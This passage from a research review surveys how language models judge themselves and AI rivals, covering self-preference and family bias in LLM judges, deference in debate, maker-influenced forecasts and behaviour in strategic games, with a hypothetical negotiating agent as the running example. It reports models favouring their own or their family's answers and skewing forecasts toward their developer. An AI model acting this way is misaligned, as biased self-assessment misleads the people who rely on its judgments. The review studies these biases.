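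The biases were small, with self-bias around 0.02, but most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.00, so this was enough to change the order of close competitors such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The method also assumes that judges and human raters share any other bias, such as a preference for a certain style. If a judge scores answers with bullet points higher than the raters do and also writes more bullet points itself, the regression will count some of that preference as self-bias.

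Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used three other language models as the reference in place of humans. They calculated how often a judge preferred its own answers and subtracted how often the reference models preferred them. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B, it preferred its own 52.3% of the time. The reference models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated itself. It would have looked biased if compared only with the Llama model, which preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time.

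Larger models were usually less biased in these tests. The smallest Qwen2.5 model preferred its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the reference models did, compared with 2.1 points for the one with 14 billion parameters. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known correct answers and found that stronger models prefer their own answers more, largely because those answers are better. Harmful bias remained mainly on items the judge had answered badly, and letting the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced it.

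The objection is therefore partly right, since a strong model that prefers its own work for good reason does not misjudge the strength gap. But it can still misjudge particular arguments, which could be harmful in a dispute. If Astra misreads a clause in the supply contract, it may write a bad argument and then approve it because of the same misreading.

### Family bias in panels of judges

An agent usually faces a rival from another family, so it also matters whether models favour others from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of open models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge saw its own answers, so any favouritism was toward its family.

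Awuni and colleagues measured family bias by holding the family constant and changing the judge. For example, they asked whether Qwen answers did better with the Qwen judge than with the other three. Subtracting the support a judge gives other families from the support it gives its own wouldn't measure bias reliably, because a judge from a strong family should support that family more. The table shows both calculations. Support is the share of comparisons a family wins, counting a tie as half a win.

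| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's support for other families | Obvious measure | Other judges' support for this family | Corrected measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | +0.160 | 0.544 | +0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | +0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | +0.057 | 0.459 | +0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | +0.056 | 0.509 | +0.034 |

The obvious measure shows strong bias in Qwen and none in Yi, but the corrected measure shows equal bias in both. Yi's answers were the weakest, and its judge seemed fair only because favouritism raised their scores to about the level of the rest.

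All four families did 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points better with their own judge. Adding human judgments of quality to the analysis did not reduce the effect, although the two human raters agreed on only about two-thirds of the items.

The judges were also rather unreliable, choosing a different winner in 55.4% of comparisons when the answers appeared in the opposite order. Awuni and colleagues counted these comparisons as ties, which removed the effect of order but may have hidden some family bias.

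Newer models from two other families show a smaller effect on a different task. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges of personality traits in models' answers. Replacing the Gemini judge with the Claude judge lowered the Gemini models' average trait scores by 0.025 and raised the Claude models' by 0.016, relative to the GPT models. Family bias would shift the scores in these directions, but judging a trait such as politeness is even less like estimating capability than judging the quality of an answer is.

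### Self-preference with the names hidden

If models favoured their own answers because of the name attached, hiding the name would remove the bias. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested this on medical questions with more recent models. Eight models from four developers each answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written which.

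The main measure keeps the answer fixed and compares its judges:

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

A lower rank is better, so a positive result means the model places its own answer higher than the other models do. All eight models had a positive result, and the average was 1.22 places. The table shows six of the models. The ranks are derived from the win rates and rank biases that Ansari and colleagues report.

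| Model | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the others | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

GPT-5.6 Sol usually ranked its own answers first or second, while the other judges ranked them in the middle. The small Qwen model ranked its own answers near the bottom, close to where the other judges ranked them, so self-preference does not always lead a model to rank itself first.

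Opus 5's result is hard to compare with those of the GPT models. The other judges ranked its answers second on average, so it could not have ranked them much more than one place higher. It came close to that limit by ranking its own answers first almost every time.

The judges could not see any names in this test, so names cannot explain the bias. When Ansari and colleagues then showed the judges which model had written each answer to 200 of the questions, the average bias on those questions fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Hiding the names therefore does not remedy the bias.

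The cause must be something in the answers themselves, possibly their style. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both models' answers in the same lively style, and Llama-3.1-8B's bias fell from 18.7 percentage points to 7.2. Familiarity may also contribute. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice as much probability to each piece of text in an answer from their own family than to text from other families. When they added this measure to their regression, the estimated family bias shrank by 61%, though that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the bias.

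An older explanation is that a judge recognises its own writing and favours it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. But models rarely recognised their own writing in later tests by Bai and colleagues, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A model can rate its own answers highly without recognising them or having any preference for itself. If its standard for a good answer favours caution and plenty of references, it will write that kind of answer and then reward it by the same standard when it acts as a judge.

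These results are compatible with those of Lehr and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o's preference for a name depended on knowing that the name was its own. Ansari and colleagues told each judge in the prompt that it was an expert US physician. A label such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" may mean little to a judge that does not know which version it is. Ansari and colleagues' experiment shows that self-preference can exist without names, but not how a judge would behave if it knew its own name.

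Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing the rankings with physicians' opinions. GPT-5.6 Sol could be right about its own answers and the other seven judges wrong, although the same can't be true of every model at once. The bias was also smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

In the billing dispute, this kind of self-preference could affect Astra even if it knew nothing about its opponent. Astra would write the argument it finds most convincing, so if it reread both sides' letters to estimate its chance of winning, the estimate would probably be too high. The supplier's agent could make the same mistake, and both agents would then overestimate their chances.

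### Deferring to a peer in debate

Models that grade their own answers generously do not necessarily defend them. In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measures conformity, the share of disagreements after which an agent adopts its peer's answer, and obstinacy, the share after which it keeps its own.

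An agent could have good reason to change its mind, so Choi and colleagues separated its belief in each answer from the weight it gives to the answer's source:

conformity − obstinacy = [(b_peer − b_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / T

Here b_peer and b_own are the agent's initial beliefs in the two answers, w_peer and w_own are the extra weights it gives an answer for being its peer's or its own, and T is the total of all the weights. The agents were copies of the same model, so the difference in beliefs should average to zero. Any large gap that remains must come from the labels "your most recent opinion" and "other agents' opinions". Removing the labels should make the two extra weights equal and close the gap.

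The results for Qwen2.5-32B on medical exam questions fit this prediction:

| Labels | Adopts the peer's answer | Keeps its own answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 80.0% | 19.2% | 0.608 |
| Removed | 51.2% | 48.8% | 0.024 |

The labels shifted agents toward their peers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Both exceptions involved Mistral-7B. This deference was often a mistake. Removing the labels made Qwen2.5-32B 64.3% less likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one, but only 14.9% less likely to correct a wrong answer.

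Anonymising the answers works in these debates, where the labels cause the bias, but not for the medical judges, whose bias comes from the answers themselves.

Choi and colleagues' debating agents did not know the names of their peers' models, so the results are not evidence about family bias. Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, tested the effect of model names in TRUST, a system in which three models score political statements and may revise their scores after seeing the others'. Dietrich measured how far each model moved its score toward the average of its two peers' scores, on a scale from −2 to +2.

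| Models in the group | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.239 | 0.208 |
| Three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.469 | 0.432 |
| Three copies of GPT-5.2 | 0.653 | 0.566 |
| One of each | 0.391 | 0.422 |

On average, the models in every group moved toward their peers' scores, whether or not they could see the peers' names. The mixed group is the most relevant to family bias because each model's peers came from rival developers. Models in that group moved slightly less when they could see the rivals' names, which is consistent with family bias, but none of the groups showed a statistically significant difference between visible and hidden names.

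The figures may also overstate deference. A model that scores a statement unusually high by chance will probably score it lower the second time, which will often bring its score closer to those of its peers even if their scores don't influence it.

Deference and self-preference can exist in the same model because they arise in different tasks. A judge compares finished answers, while a debater must decide whether to contradict someone. Developers train assistants to be agreeable, so a debater may give way to a peer that it doesn't consider stronger. Astra might overrate its own letters and still accept the supplier's offer. However, the agents in these studies were working toward a shared answer, and an agent told to recover as much money as possible may be less willing to give way.

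### Forecasts that involve the model's own maker

Very few experiments test whether a model's loyalty affects its forecasts. *Value Leakage* (2026) comes closest. It asked six models for the probability that the AI bubble would burst within five years, and varied which AI company the prompt named as a possible investment. The choice of company should make almost no difference to whether the bubble bursts, but all three Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no bias toward OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 1.2% higher when the company was Google.

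The Claude results show that a model's maker can influence a market forecast, but a model that gives better odds to investors in Anthropic might still judge Claude's test scores accurately. The results for GPT and Gemini suggest that a bias found in one developer's models may not exist in another's.

Models may favour a competitor's family over their own. Bai and colleagues found that models tended to attribute high-quality writing to GPT or Claude, whoever had written it. When Claude models had to choose between those two, they often chose Claude. For a model from a smaller developer, this bias towards famous names could outweigh any self-preference and lead it to overrate its rivals.

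A direct test of family bias in forecasting could use the same idea as Awuni and colleagues' corrected measure. An experimenter would ask models from two families to predict the scores of the same two systems, as in this invented example:

| Forecaster | Prediction for a Claude system | Prediction for a GPT system | Claude's predicted lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Claude model | 78% | 70% | +8 |
| A GPT model | 72% | 74% | −2 |

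The two predicted leads differ by 10 points. The true strength of the systems cannot explain this, because both forecasters judged the same pair. General pessimism cannot explain it either, because it would lower both of a forecaster's predictions and leave the lead unchanged. But each model might have more information about its own family, so the experimenter would also need the true scores. If they were 72% and 70%, each forecaster would have predicted its rival's score exactly and overestimated its own family's, by 6 points for the Claude model and 4 for the GPT model. Shan and colleagues already have such forecasts from three developers' models, so this test would need little new data.

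## What models assume about unnamed AI opponents in games

An agent may know that it is dealing with another AI system without knowing which one. If the supplier in the billing dispute keeps its agent's model secret, Astra can't recall facts about that model or favour it because of its name, so its estimate of the agent's capabilities depends on what it assumes about AI systems in general. Researchers have inferred this assumption from the moves models make in simple games. In the largest of these experiments, most models expected AI opponents to reason much further than people do, and many of them overestimated how far those opponents would reason.

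### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In a game economists call a beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average pick wins.

If the other players pick at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. A player who expects the others to work that out should guess 22, and one who expects them to take that step too should guess 15. After k steps of this reasoning,

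guess = 50 × (2/3)^k

The guesses shrink towards 0, the game's Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

A player's guess shows what it expects the others to do. With many players, the best guess is two-thirds of the expected average, so a player's expected average is 1.5 times its guess. Someone who guesses 20 expects an average of about 30, and someone who guesses 0 expects everyone else to guess 0 too. A player's imputed rationality is the depth of reasoning it attributes to its opponents. A low guess is not necessarily a good one, because a player who understands the game perfectly and guesses 0 will lose to someone who guesses 15 if the average is 25.

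### Humans, other AI models and "AI models like you"

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave this game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompt described the opponents as humans, as other AI models or as "AI models like you". Each model answered each version 50 times, which makes 4,200 trials. These are the median guesses of six of the models:

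| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.25 | 3.25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Twelve models behaved like GPT-5, guessing about 20 against humans and usually 0 against any AI. Nine, including most of the recent Claude models, guessed lower against AI opponents than against humans but did not usually guess 0 in both versions of the game with AI opponents. The other seven, mostly older or smaller models, either did not clearly distinguish humans from AI systems or guessed higher against models like themselves than against other AI models.

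For the 21 models in the first two groups, the median guesses were 20 against humans, 0 against other AI models and 0 against "AI models like you". The gap between guesses against humans and guesses against other AI models had a median of 20 points and a mean of 15.64. The gap between guesses against other AI models and guesses against "AI models like you" had a median of 0 and a mean of 1.15. The nine models in the second group account for all of this second gap, with an average of 2.7 points.

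### Do models rank themselves as the most rational?

Kim concludes that these 21 models consider themselves the most rational players, followed by other AI systems and then humans, and treats this ranking as a sign of self-awareness. All 21 expected more rational play from AI systems than from humans, which is strong evidence for that part of the ranking. But a model could make that distinction without any view of itself if it believed that computers are more logical than people, a common idea in the text that models learn from.

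The evidence that models rank themselves above other AI systems is weaker. Kim acknowledges that the game can't measure this preference in a model that already guesses 0 against other AI systems, because its guess can't go any lower. Mean guesses partly avoid this problem, because even these models sometimes guessed above 0. Of the 21 models, 20 had a lower mean against "AI models like you" than against other AI models. GPT-4.1's mean, for example, fell from 5.10 to 0.86. The phrase "like you" therefore seems to lower guesses, but at least two explanations for this don't involve a model thinking it is superior.

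One explanation is that the model takes the phrase to mean that its opponents will reason as it does. Suppose a mediocre player settles on 9 and believes that everyone else will do the same. The target would then be 6, so 6 would be a better guess. But the others would also switch to 6, making the target 4, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0. The player reaches 0 by assuming that its opponents are the same as itself, without assuming that any of them is especially clever.

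The other explanation is that "like you" rules out weak opponents. "Other AI models" could include GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually guessed 50. GPT-5 would be right to predict lower guesses from models like itself than from a random selection of AI systems.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested the effect of similarity in a game where neither player can outsmart the other. Two players each named something, such as a city, and were rewarded for giving the same answer or, in another version, for giving different ones. When the prompt described a model's partner as an identical copy instead of another language model, the rate of matching answers rose by 1.7 percentage points when matching was rewarded and fell by 2.0 points when differing was rewarded. Both changes were improvements, so the models made some use of the information. Their written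 reasoning changed much more than their answers did, which is a reason not to infer too much from what a model writes about its opponent.

### Do models expect too much of AI opponents?

Kim's data can be used to check the models' expectations against the guesses AI models made. The models never played one another, but their guesses against "other AI models" show what would have happened if they had. The table averages each model's mean guess over different groups of opponents.

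| Opponents | Average guess | Winning target |
|---|---|---|
| All 28 models | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| The 21 models that distinguished AI systems from humans | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| The 12 models that usually guessed 0 against AI systems | 1.6 | 1.0 |

(Kim's summary gives 5.39 for the 21 models, but the figures for the individual models average 4.9.)

Against all 28 models, the target would be about 5.8, so a guess of 0 is too low. A better reasoner can lose this game by assuming that the other models reason equally well. If each model entered its median guess instead, the target would be 5.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win with a guess of 5. GPT-5 would lose to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

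Claude Sonnet 4.5 underrated its AI opponents, since its guess of 9 implies that it expected an average of 13.5. Seven of the nine models in the second group made the same error. Most of the recent Claude models underrated their opponents, while the models that guessed 0 overrated theirs.

The size of the error depends on which opponents the models assumed, since the prompt named none. In Kim's paper, the printed prompt says "other AI models", but the results section refers to "advanced" AI models. If the models did see the word "advanced", the 21-model group is a fairer comparison, and the target falls to 3.3. If the opponents are only the 12 models that usually guessed 0, a guess of 0 is almost right.

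The calculation also assumes that each model chose its guess by predicting the others' guesses, but a model might instead have repeated the textbook solution. GPT-4.1 nano's median guess was 0 even against humans, which suggests that it gave that solution regardless of who was playing.

Models also expect too much of human opponents. A guess of 20 against humans implies an expected average of 30. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026), human players suggested 36.56 on average, and those in the earlier experiment it repeats suggested 43.93. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had models play against human groups with different levels of expertise. According to SUFE's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Study*, the models guessed close to 0 against people at game theory conferences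 and much higher against first-year students, but generally overestimated people. The models were good at judging which group would reason further but worse at judging how far, much as a model can rank AI systems correctly while misjudging their scores.

### Recall and reasoning in newer models

The newest models in Kim's study came out in 2025, and there seems to be no direct replication with models from 2026. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on a related question. They argue that the models' training data probably includes decades of published results on games like Kim's, so a model could give the right answer from memory. A model could even produce the contrast between 20 and 0 by recalling that people usually guess in the twenties or thirties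 and that perfectly rational players guess 0.

Zhang and Sarkar therefore built a new game and adapted three known ones so that each depth of reasoning leads to a different choice. In one of the adapted games, they also changed the numbers so that the published answer no longer worked. In this version, two players each request between 50 and 70 points and receive what they request. A player gets a bonus of 24 points for requesting exactly 2 fewer than the opponent, or 8 points for requesting exactly 1 fewer. The simplest request is 70. The best reply to 70 is 68, the best reply to 68 is 66, and so on down to 50 after ten steps. Each of these requests takes a different number of steps, so the experimenter can tell how far the player has reasoned.

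When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models usually chose the right request, even against opponents several steps deep. When they were wrong, they had usually miscounted the steps and then chosen the right request for the level they had settled on. They did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from its past moves.

These results weaken the explanation that models guess 0 in Kim's game because they can't work out a better reply. Models can calculate the best reply to a mediocre opponent if they know it is mediocre. Kim's prompts didn't include that information, so the models had to make their own assumption. Using Kim's three descriptions of the opponent in this request game would show whether models still make that assumption when they can't remember the answer. It would also leave more room to measure differences between responses to "other AI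 models" and "AI models like you".

### Offers to an AI that can refuse

The ultimatum game is closer to the billing dispute. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A rational responder who cares only about money would accept any positive amount, but people often refuse offers they consider unfair.

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models propose how to split sums from $10 to $10,000. When playing for themselves, four of the six offered a person more than they offered an AI. GPT-5 mini offered an AI about 7% and a person about 18%. It wrote in one explanation that a rational responder should accept anything above zero.

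That assumption would have been correct if GPT-5 mini had faced a copy of itself. As a responder, it accepted as little as 0.23% of the money on average. But Mistral 7B, a small open model, required at least 47% on average, so it would usually have rejected GPT-5 mini's offer, leaving both with nothing. An agent that makes this mistake in the billing dispute might offer the supplier a very small payment, assuming a rational opponent would accept it, and end up in a long argument.

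The other two models offered an AI more than they offered a person. Llama 3.3 70B, playing for itself, offered an AI almost all of the money. In many of their explanations, the models described refusal as the main danger and recommended generous offers to avoid it. So not all models assume that an AI opponent will accept very little, and a high offer may reflect uncertainty about the opponent more than respect for its reasoning.

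### When the opponent has the model's own name

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested what happens when a model is told that it is playing against itself. In each of 20 rounds, two models received 10 points and decided how many to put into a shared pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so

points earned = (10 − own contribution) + 1.6 × total contributions / 2

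A player gets back only 0.8 of each point it contributes, so it always earns more in a single round by keeping everything. But if both players contribute everything, each earns 16 points, compared with 10 if neither contributes.

The prompt described the opponent either as another AI agent or by the model's own name. In the first two studies the name was false, because GPT-4o was playing against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick against Qwen3. Some prompts also included an instruction to prioritise either the common good or the model's own score. The table shows how much the average contribution changed when the prompt gave the opponent the model's own name, in games where both players had the same instruction.

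| Model | Study 1, common good | Study 1, own score | Study 2, common good | Study 2, own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

In the first study, all four models contributed more when told they were playing a copy of themselves if their instructions were to maximise their own score, but less if their instructions were to serve the common good. The increase makes sense if a model expects a copy to do whatever it does, because 16 points each is better than 10. The decrease is harder to explain. Long and Teplica suggest that the models may have been wary of being exploited, but say they are uncertain why the name made a difference. If the models favoured their own names, they should have contributed more under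 either instruction.

The differences mostly shrank, and some reversed, in the second study, which reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasons and no longer reminded the models every round who they were playing. In a third study, each model played three actual copies of itself. Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when it was told about the copies and asked to serve the common good, although it had contributed less in the first study.

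It is also unclear whether the models knew that the name was their own. When the prompt said "You will play a game with GPT-4o", GPT-4o had to know its own name to understand that it was playing itself, and models often don't know their own version. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 noticed the name "Claude Sonnet 4" and concluded only that it might be playing against another AI. For a model that doesn't recognise its name, the experiment compares a named opponent with an unnamed one. The results are good evidence that a few words about an opponent can change a model's moves, but they don't show that models consider their copies more rational.

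### What people expect of AI opponents

People also expect AI opponents to be more rational than humans. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the two-thirds game in groups of three for a prize of £3. They guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who guessed 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the AI systems, six said the systems could reason their way to 0, and four expected them to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize.

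Some of the drop may have come from practice, because the students always played against one another first. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session in which the students had practised least before playing one another, the difference fell to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically significant.

The students had overrated their opponents, ChatGPT (running on GPT-3.5) and Claude 2, which both guessed 50. But the mistake did not hurt them, because in a group of three each guess has a large effect on the average. If a student guessed 0, the target was 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. A guess of 0 would have lost against Kim's 28 models.

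The students and Kim's models adjusted their guesses in the same direction, though many of the models adjusted much more. They may share the assumption because models learn from what people write about AI. But the assumption does not always affect how people play. *Not Yet* (2026) reports a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited forces among several battlefields. People hardly changed their strategies when the competition included entries from language models, and they beat those entries on average.

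## Whether these errors make models underrate current opponents

A model is most likely to underrate its opponent when the opponent is newer. The argument is much weaker for two models of the same generation, because their errors about themselves and each other may cancel. No published experiment seems to have asked models to rate a named, newer opponent before a contest, so any conclusion depends on premises that researchers have tested separately or not at all.

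### The argument and its premises

The argument that models underrate current opponents has four premises:

1. A model takes the frontier at its training cutoff for the present one.
2. It therefore rates a newer rival no higher than the best system it knows.
3. It rates itself at or near the level of that system.
4. It favours its own side.

If all four hold, a model will consider itself at least equal to a newer rival, whatever the rival's real strength. That is a mistake if the rival is stronger, or if the two are equal and favouritism leads the model to rank itself higher.

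The best evidence that models hold outdated beliefs about the frontier comes from the Opper roundtable, where Grok 4.6 dismissed the names of newer systems and kept comparing the ones it remembered. The best counterexample comes from the same session, in which Claude Opus 5 worked out from those names that it was behind. Models also give late dates for scientific advances, which looks like a related mistake, but old training data cannot be the main cause. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Llama 3.3 was late by 4.9 months on average and GPT-4o by 35.9 months, although their training data ends only two months apart.

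There is very little evidence on whether a model caps its estimate of a newer rival at the level of the best system it knows. The drop in ranking accuracy after the cutoff does not settle the question. One result from Shan and colleagues is weak evidence against a strict cap. Opus 5.5 ranked systems released after its cutoff more accurately than ordering them by release date did, and a model that put every new frontier system at the same ceiling could not rank those systems. The evidence is weak because many of the systems may have been small models that fall below any ceiling.

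The premise about self-assessment fits the finding that recent models underestimate their own benchmark scores. But a model could rate itself well below the best system in its training data, in which case it would overrate its rival relative to itself. It could also be overconfident about the dispute, as models often are about particular tasks.

More experiments have found favouritism than any of the other errors, but most of those experiments concern names and the grading of texts. The best behavioural evidence comes from a study of how models choose helpers.

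### Choosing helpers by name

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models from seven developers long tasks, such as answering research questions or serving an airline's customers. Each model could hand part of a task to any of the others. In one condition it received only its peers' names, so its choice depended on its existing estimates of them. The pool included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, then among the newest models available, so most of the others' training data probably contained little or nothing about them.

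The models were not good at choosing peers by name. Gao and colleagues inferred which skill each subtask needed and looked up which peer had the best record on that skill. The models picked that peer 14.2% of the time, compared with about 10% for a random choice among ten peers.

Gao and colleagues also measured how often each model chose a peer from its own developer, compared with chance:

self-preference ratio = observed same-developer share / [(k − 1)/(N − 1)]

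Here k is the number of models from that developer in the pool, and N is the size of the pool. If a developer has three of the eleven models, each of them would choose one of the other two by chance 2/10, or 20%, of the time. A model that chose them 40% of the time would have a ratio of 2.

GPT-5.5 had the highest ratio, at 3.65, but this is based on only 52 choices. Claude models were neutral, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose other Google models less often than chance, with a ratio of 0.70. A high ratio does not prove bias, because other models from the same developer may have been the best choice. When the models also had descriptions of their peers, those from every developer besides Anthropic and Google sent a disproportionate share of their requests to those two companies' models. So models do not generally avoid their rivals' products, at least when they have some information about them.

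The models rarely asked for help, which may be more relevant to the strength gap. When given only their peers' names, they delegated 0.41 times per task on the research questions and answered 40.7% of them correctly. Gao and colleagues estimate that, under optimistic assumptions, handing each question to the peer with the best record could have raised accuracy to 67.5%. A model might delegate this rarely because it underrates its peers relative to itself, because developers trained it to do its own work, or because it is trying to save its user money.

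Choosing a helper also differs from facing an opponent, because a model gains nothing by assuming that a helper is weak and does not have to decide how much to concede.

### Three match-ups

The table shows how the errors combine in three situations, using invented Elo ratings. In each, the best system the model has information about is rated 1,500, and the model's estimates are not biased in its own favour.

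| Situation | Own rating, true | Own rating, estimated | Rival's rating, true | Rival's rating, estimated | Chance of winning, true | Chance of winning, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models are of the same generation | 1,600 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 1,500 | 50% | 50% |
| The model knows its own new name but not the rival's | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,500 | 50% | 64% |
| An older model faces a newer one | 1,600 | 1,500 | 1,700 | 1,500 | 36% | 50% |

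GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 belong to the same generation. If Astra rates both as if they were models from the previous spring, it underrates them equally and correctly predicts an even match. Any overestimate of its own chances would then have to come from favouritism or general overconfidence. The errors cancel only if the model treats both sides alike, which Claude Opus 5 did not do in the roundtable.

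If the manufacturer's system prompt tells Astra its own name but the supplier keeps its model secret, Astra may conclude from "GPT-6" that it is a generation ahead of the systems it knows, while still placing its opponent at the old level. It would then expect to win 64% of the time against an equal. However, the name alone may not raise Astra's estimate of itself. Many models also expect unnamed AI opponents to reason further than they do, which would raise Astra's estimate of its rival.

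Astra probably couldn't fill the gap by recognising its opponent's writing. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, asked models which model family had written a text. They were right 33.8% of the time when the text came from a model released before their training cutoff, and 14.9% when it came from a newer one. In another experiment, one model explained mathematics problems to a second model that had to solve them. Telling the explainer the solver's name raised the accuracy of weaker solvers by up to 10%, apparently because the explainer gave them more structured help. It made almost no difference for DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3. Choi and colleagues attributed this to the strength of those two solvers, but both were released in 2025, so the explainers may also have known little about them.

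The argument is strongest when an older model faces a newer one. The original Astra will still be in service in the summer of 2027, when a supplier could be using a much newer model. Astra's estimate would not account for the rival's lead, while the newer model might have been trained on months of tests and reviews of Astra. Astra could make this error without any favouritism, just by ignoring the progress made since its training cutoff.

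Better self-knowledge would make Astra's error worse here. If it learned that its rating was 1,600 but still put the rival at 1,500, it would expect to win 64% of the time, when the true figure was 36%. If it instead thought it was an old model rated 1,400, it would arrive at the correct 36% by accident.

### When optimism rules out a settlement

The historian Geoffrey Blainey attributed war to mutual optimism in *The Causes of War* (1973), writing that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Fearon examined this idea as a bargaining problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

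In Fearon's example, two sides can agree on how to divide $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it. If each has a 50% chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each side ($50 minus the $20 cost), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each side is certain it will win, fighting seems worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

The same reasoning gives a general condition for the billing dispute. Let p be the manufacturer's estimate of its own chance of winning and r the supplier's estimate of its own. Let c₁ and c₂ be what a contest would cost the manufacturer and the supplier, as shares of the disputed money. If both care only about the money they expect to end up with, the manufacturer will accept a share x when

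x ≥ p − c₁

and the supplier will accept the rest when

1 − x ≥ r − c₂

Both can hold only if p − c₁ is no greater than 1 − r + c₂. Rearranging gives

p + r − 1 ≤ c₁ + c₂

The left side is the amount by which the two estimated chances add up to more than one. A settlement exists only if this excess is no greater than the combined costs of the contest.

Suppose the supplier's agent is 100 Elo points stronger than the manufacturer's and correctly estimates its chance of winning at 0.64. A contest would cost each company $7,500, so the combined costs would be 0.15 of the disputed $100,000. The table shows how the outcome depends on what the manufacturer's agent believes.

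| Belief of the manufacturer's agent | Its estimated chance | Excess | Least the manufacturer will accept | Most the supplier will concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is 100 points stronger (true) | 0.36 | 0 | $28,500 | $43,500 |
| The two are equal | 0.50 | 0.14 | $42,500 | $43,500 |
| It is 50 points stronger than the rival | 0.57 | 0.21 | $49,500 | $43,500 |

With correct estimates, the two companies can settle anywhere within a $15,000 range. If the manufacturer's agent thinks the match is even, as an older model with stale information might, the range shrinks to $1,000. A deal is still possible, but the agents could easily miss it while haggling. If the manufacturer's agent also adds 50 points for itself, no deal is possible.

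Smaller errors on both sides can have the same effect. If two equal agents each overrate themselves by 50 points, the excess is also 0.14. Barkan and colleagues found that models tend to act on their own estimates, so such errors are likely to change which offers an agent accepts.

AI agents may make this problem more common by making it cheaper to argue. If a contest costs the two companies almost nothing, even slight optimism is enough to prevent a settlement, although failing to settle then does little harm. Delay and legal fees would raise the costs again.

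The example probably exaggerates how much the agents' strength matters. In it, skill alone decides the dispute, as in chess, but the contract and the delivery records would also affect the result. If those largely decided the result, a lead of 100 points would change the chance of winning by less than 14 percentage points.

### What rational opponents would learn from each other

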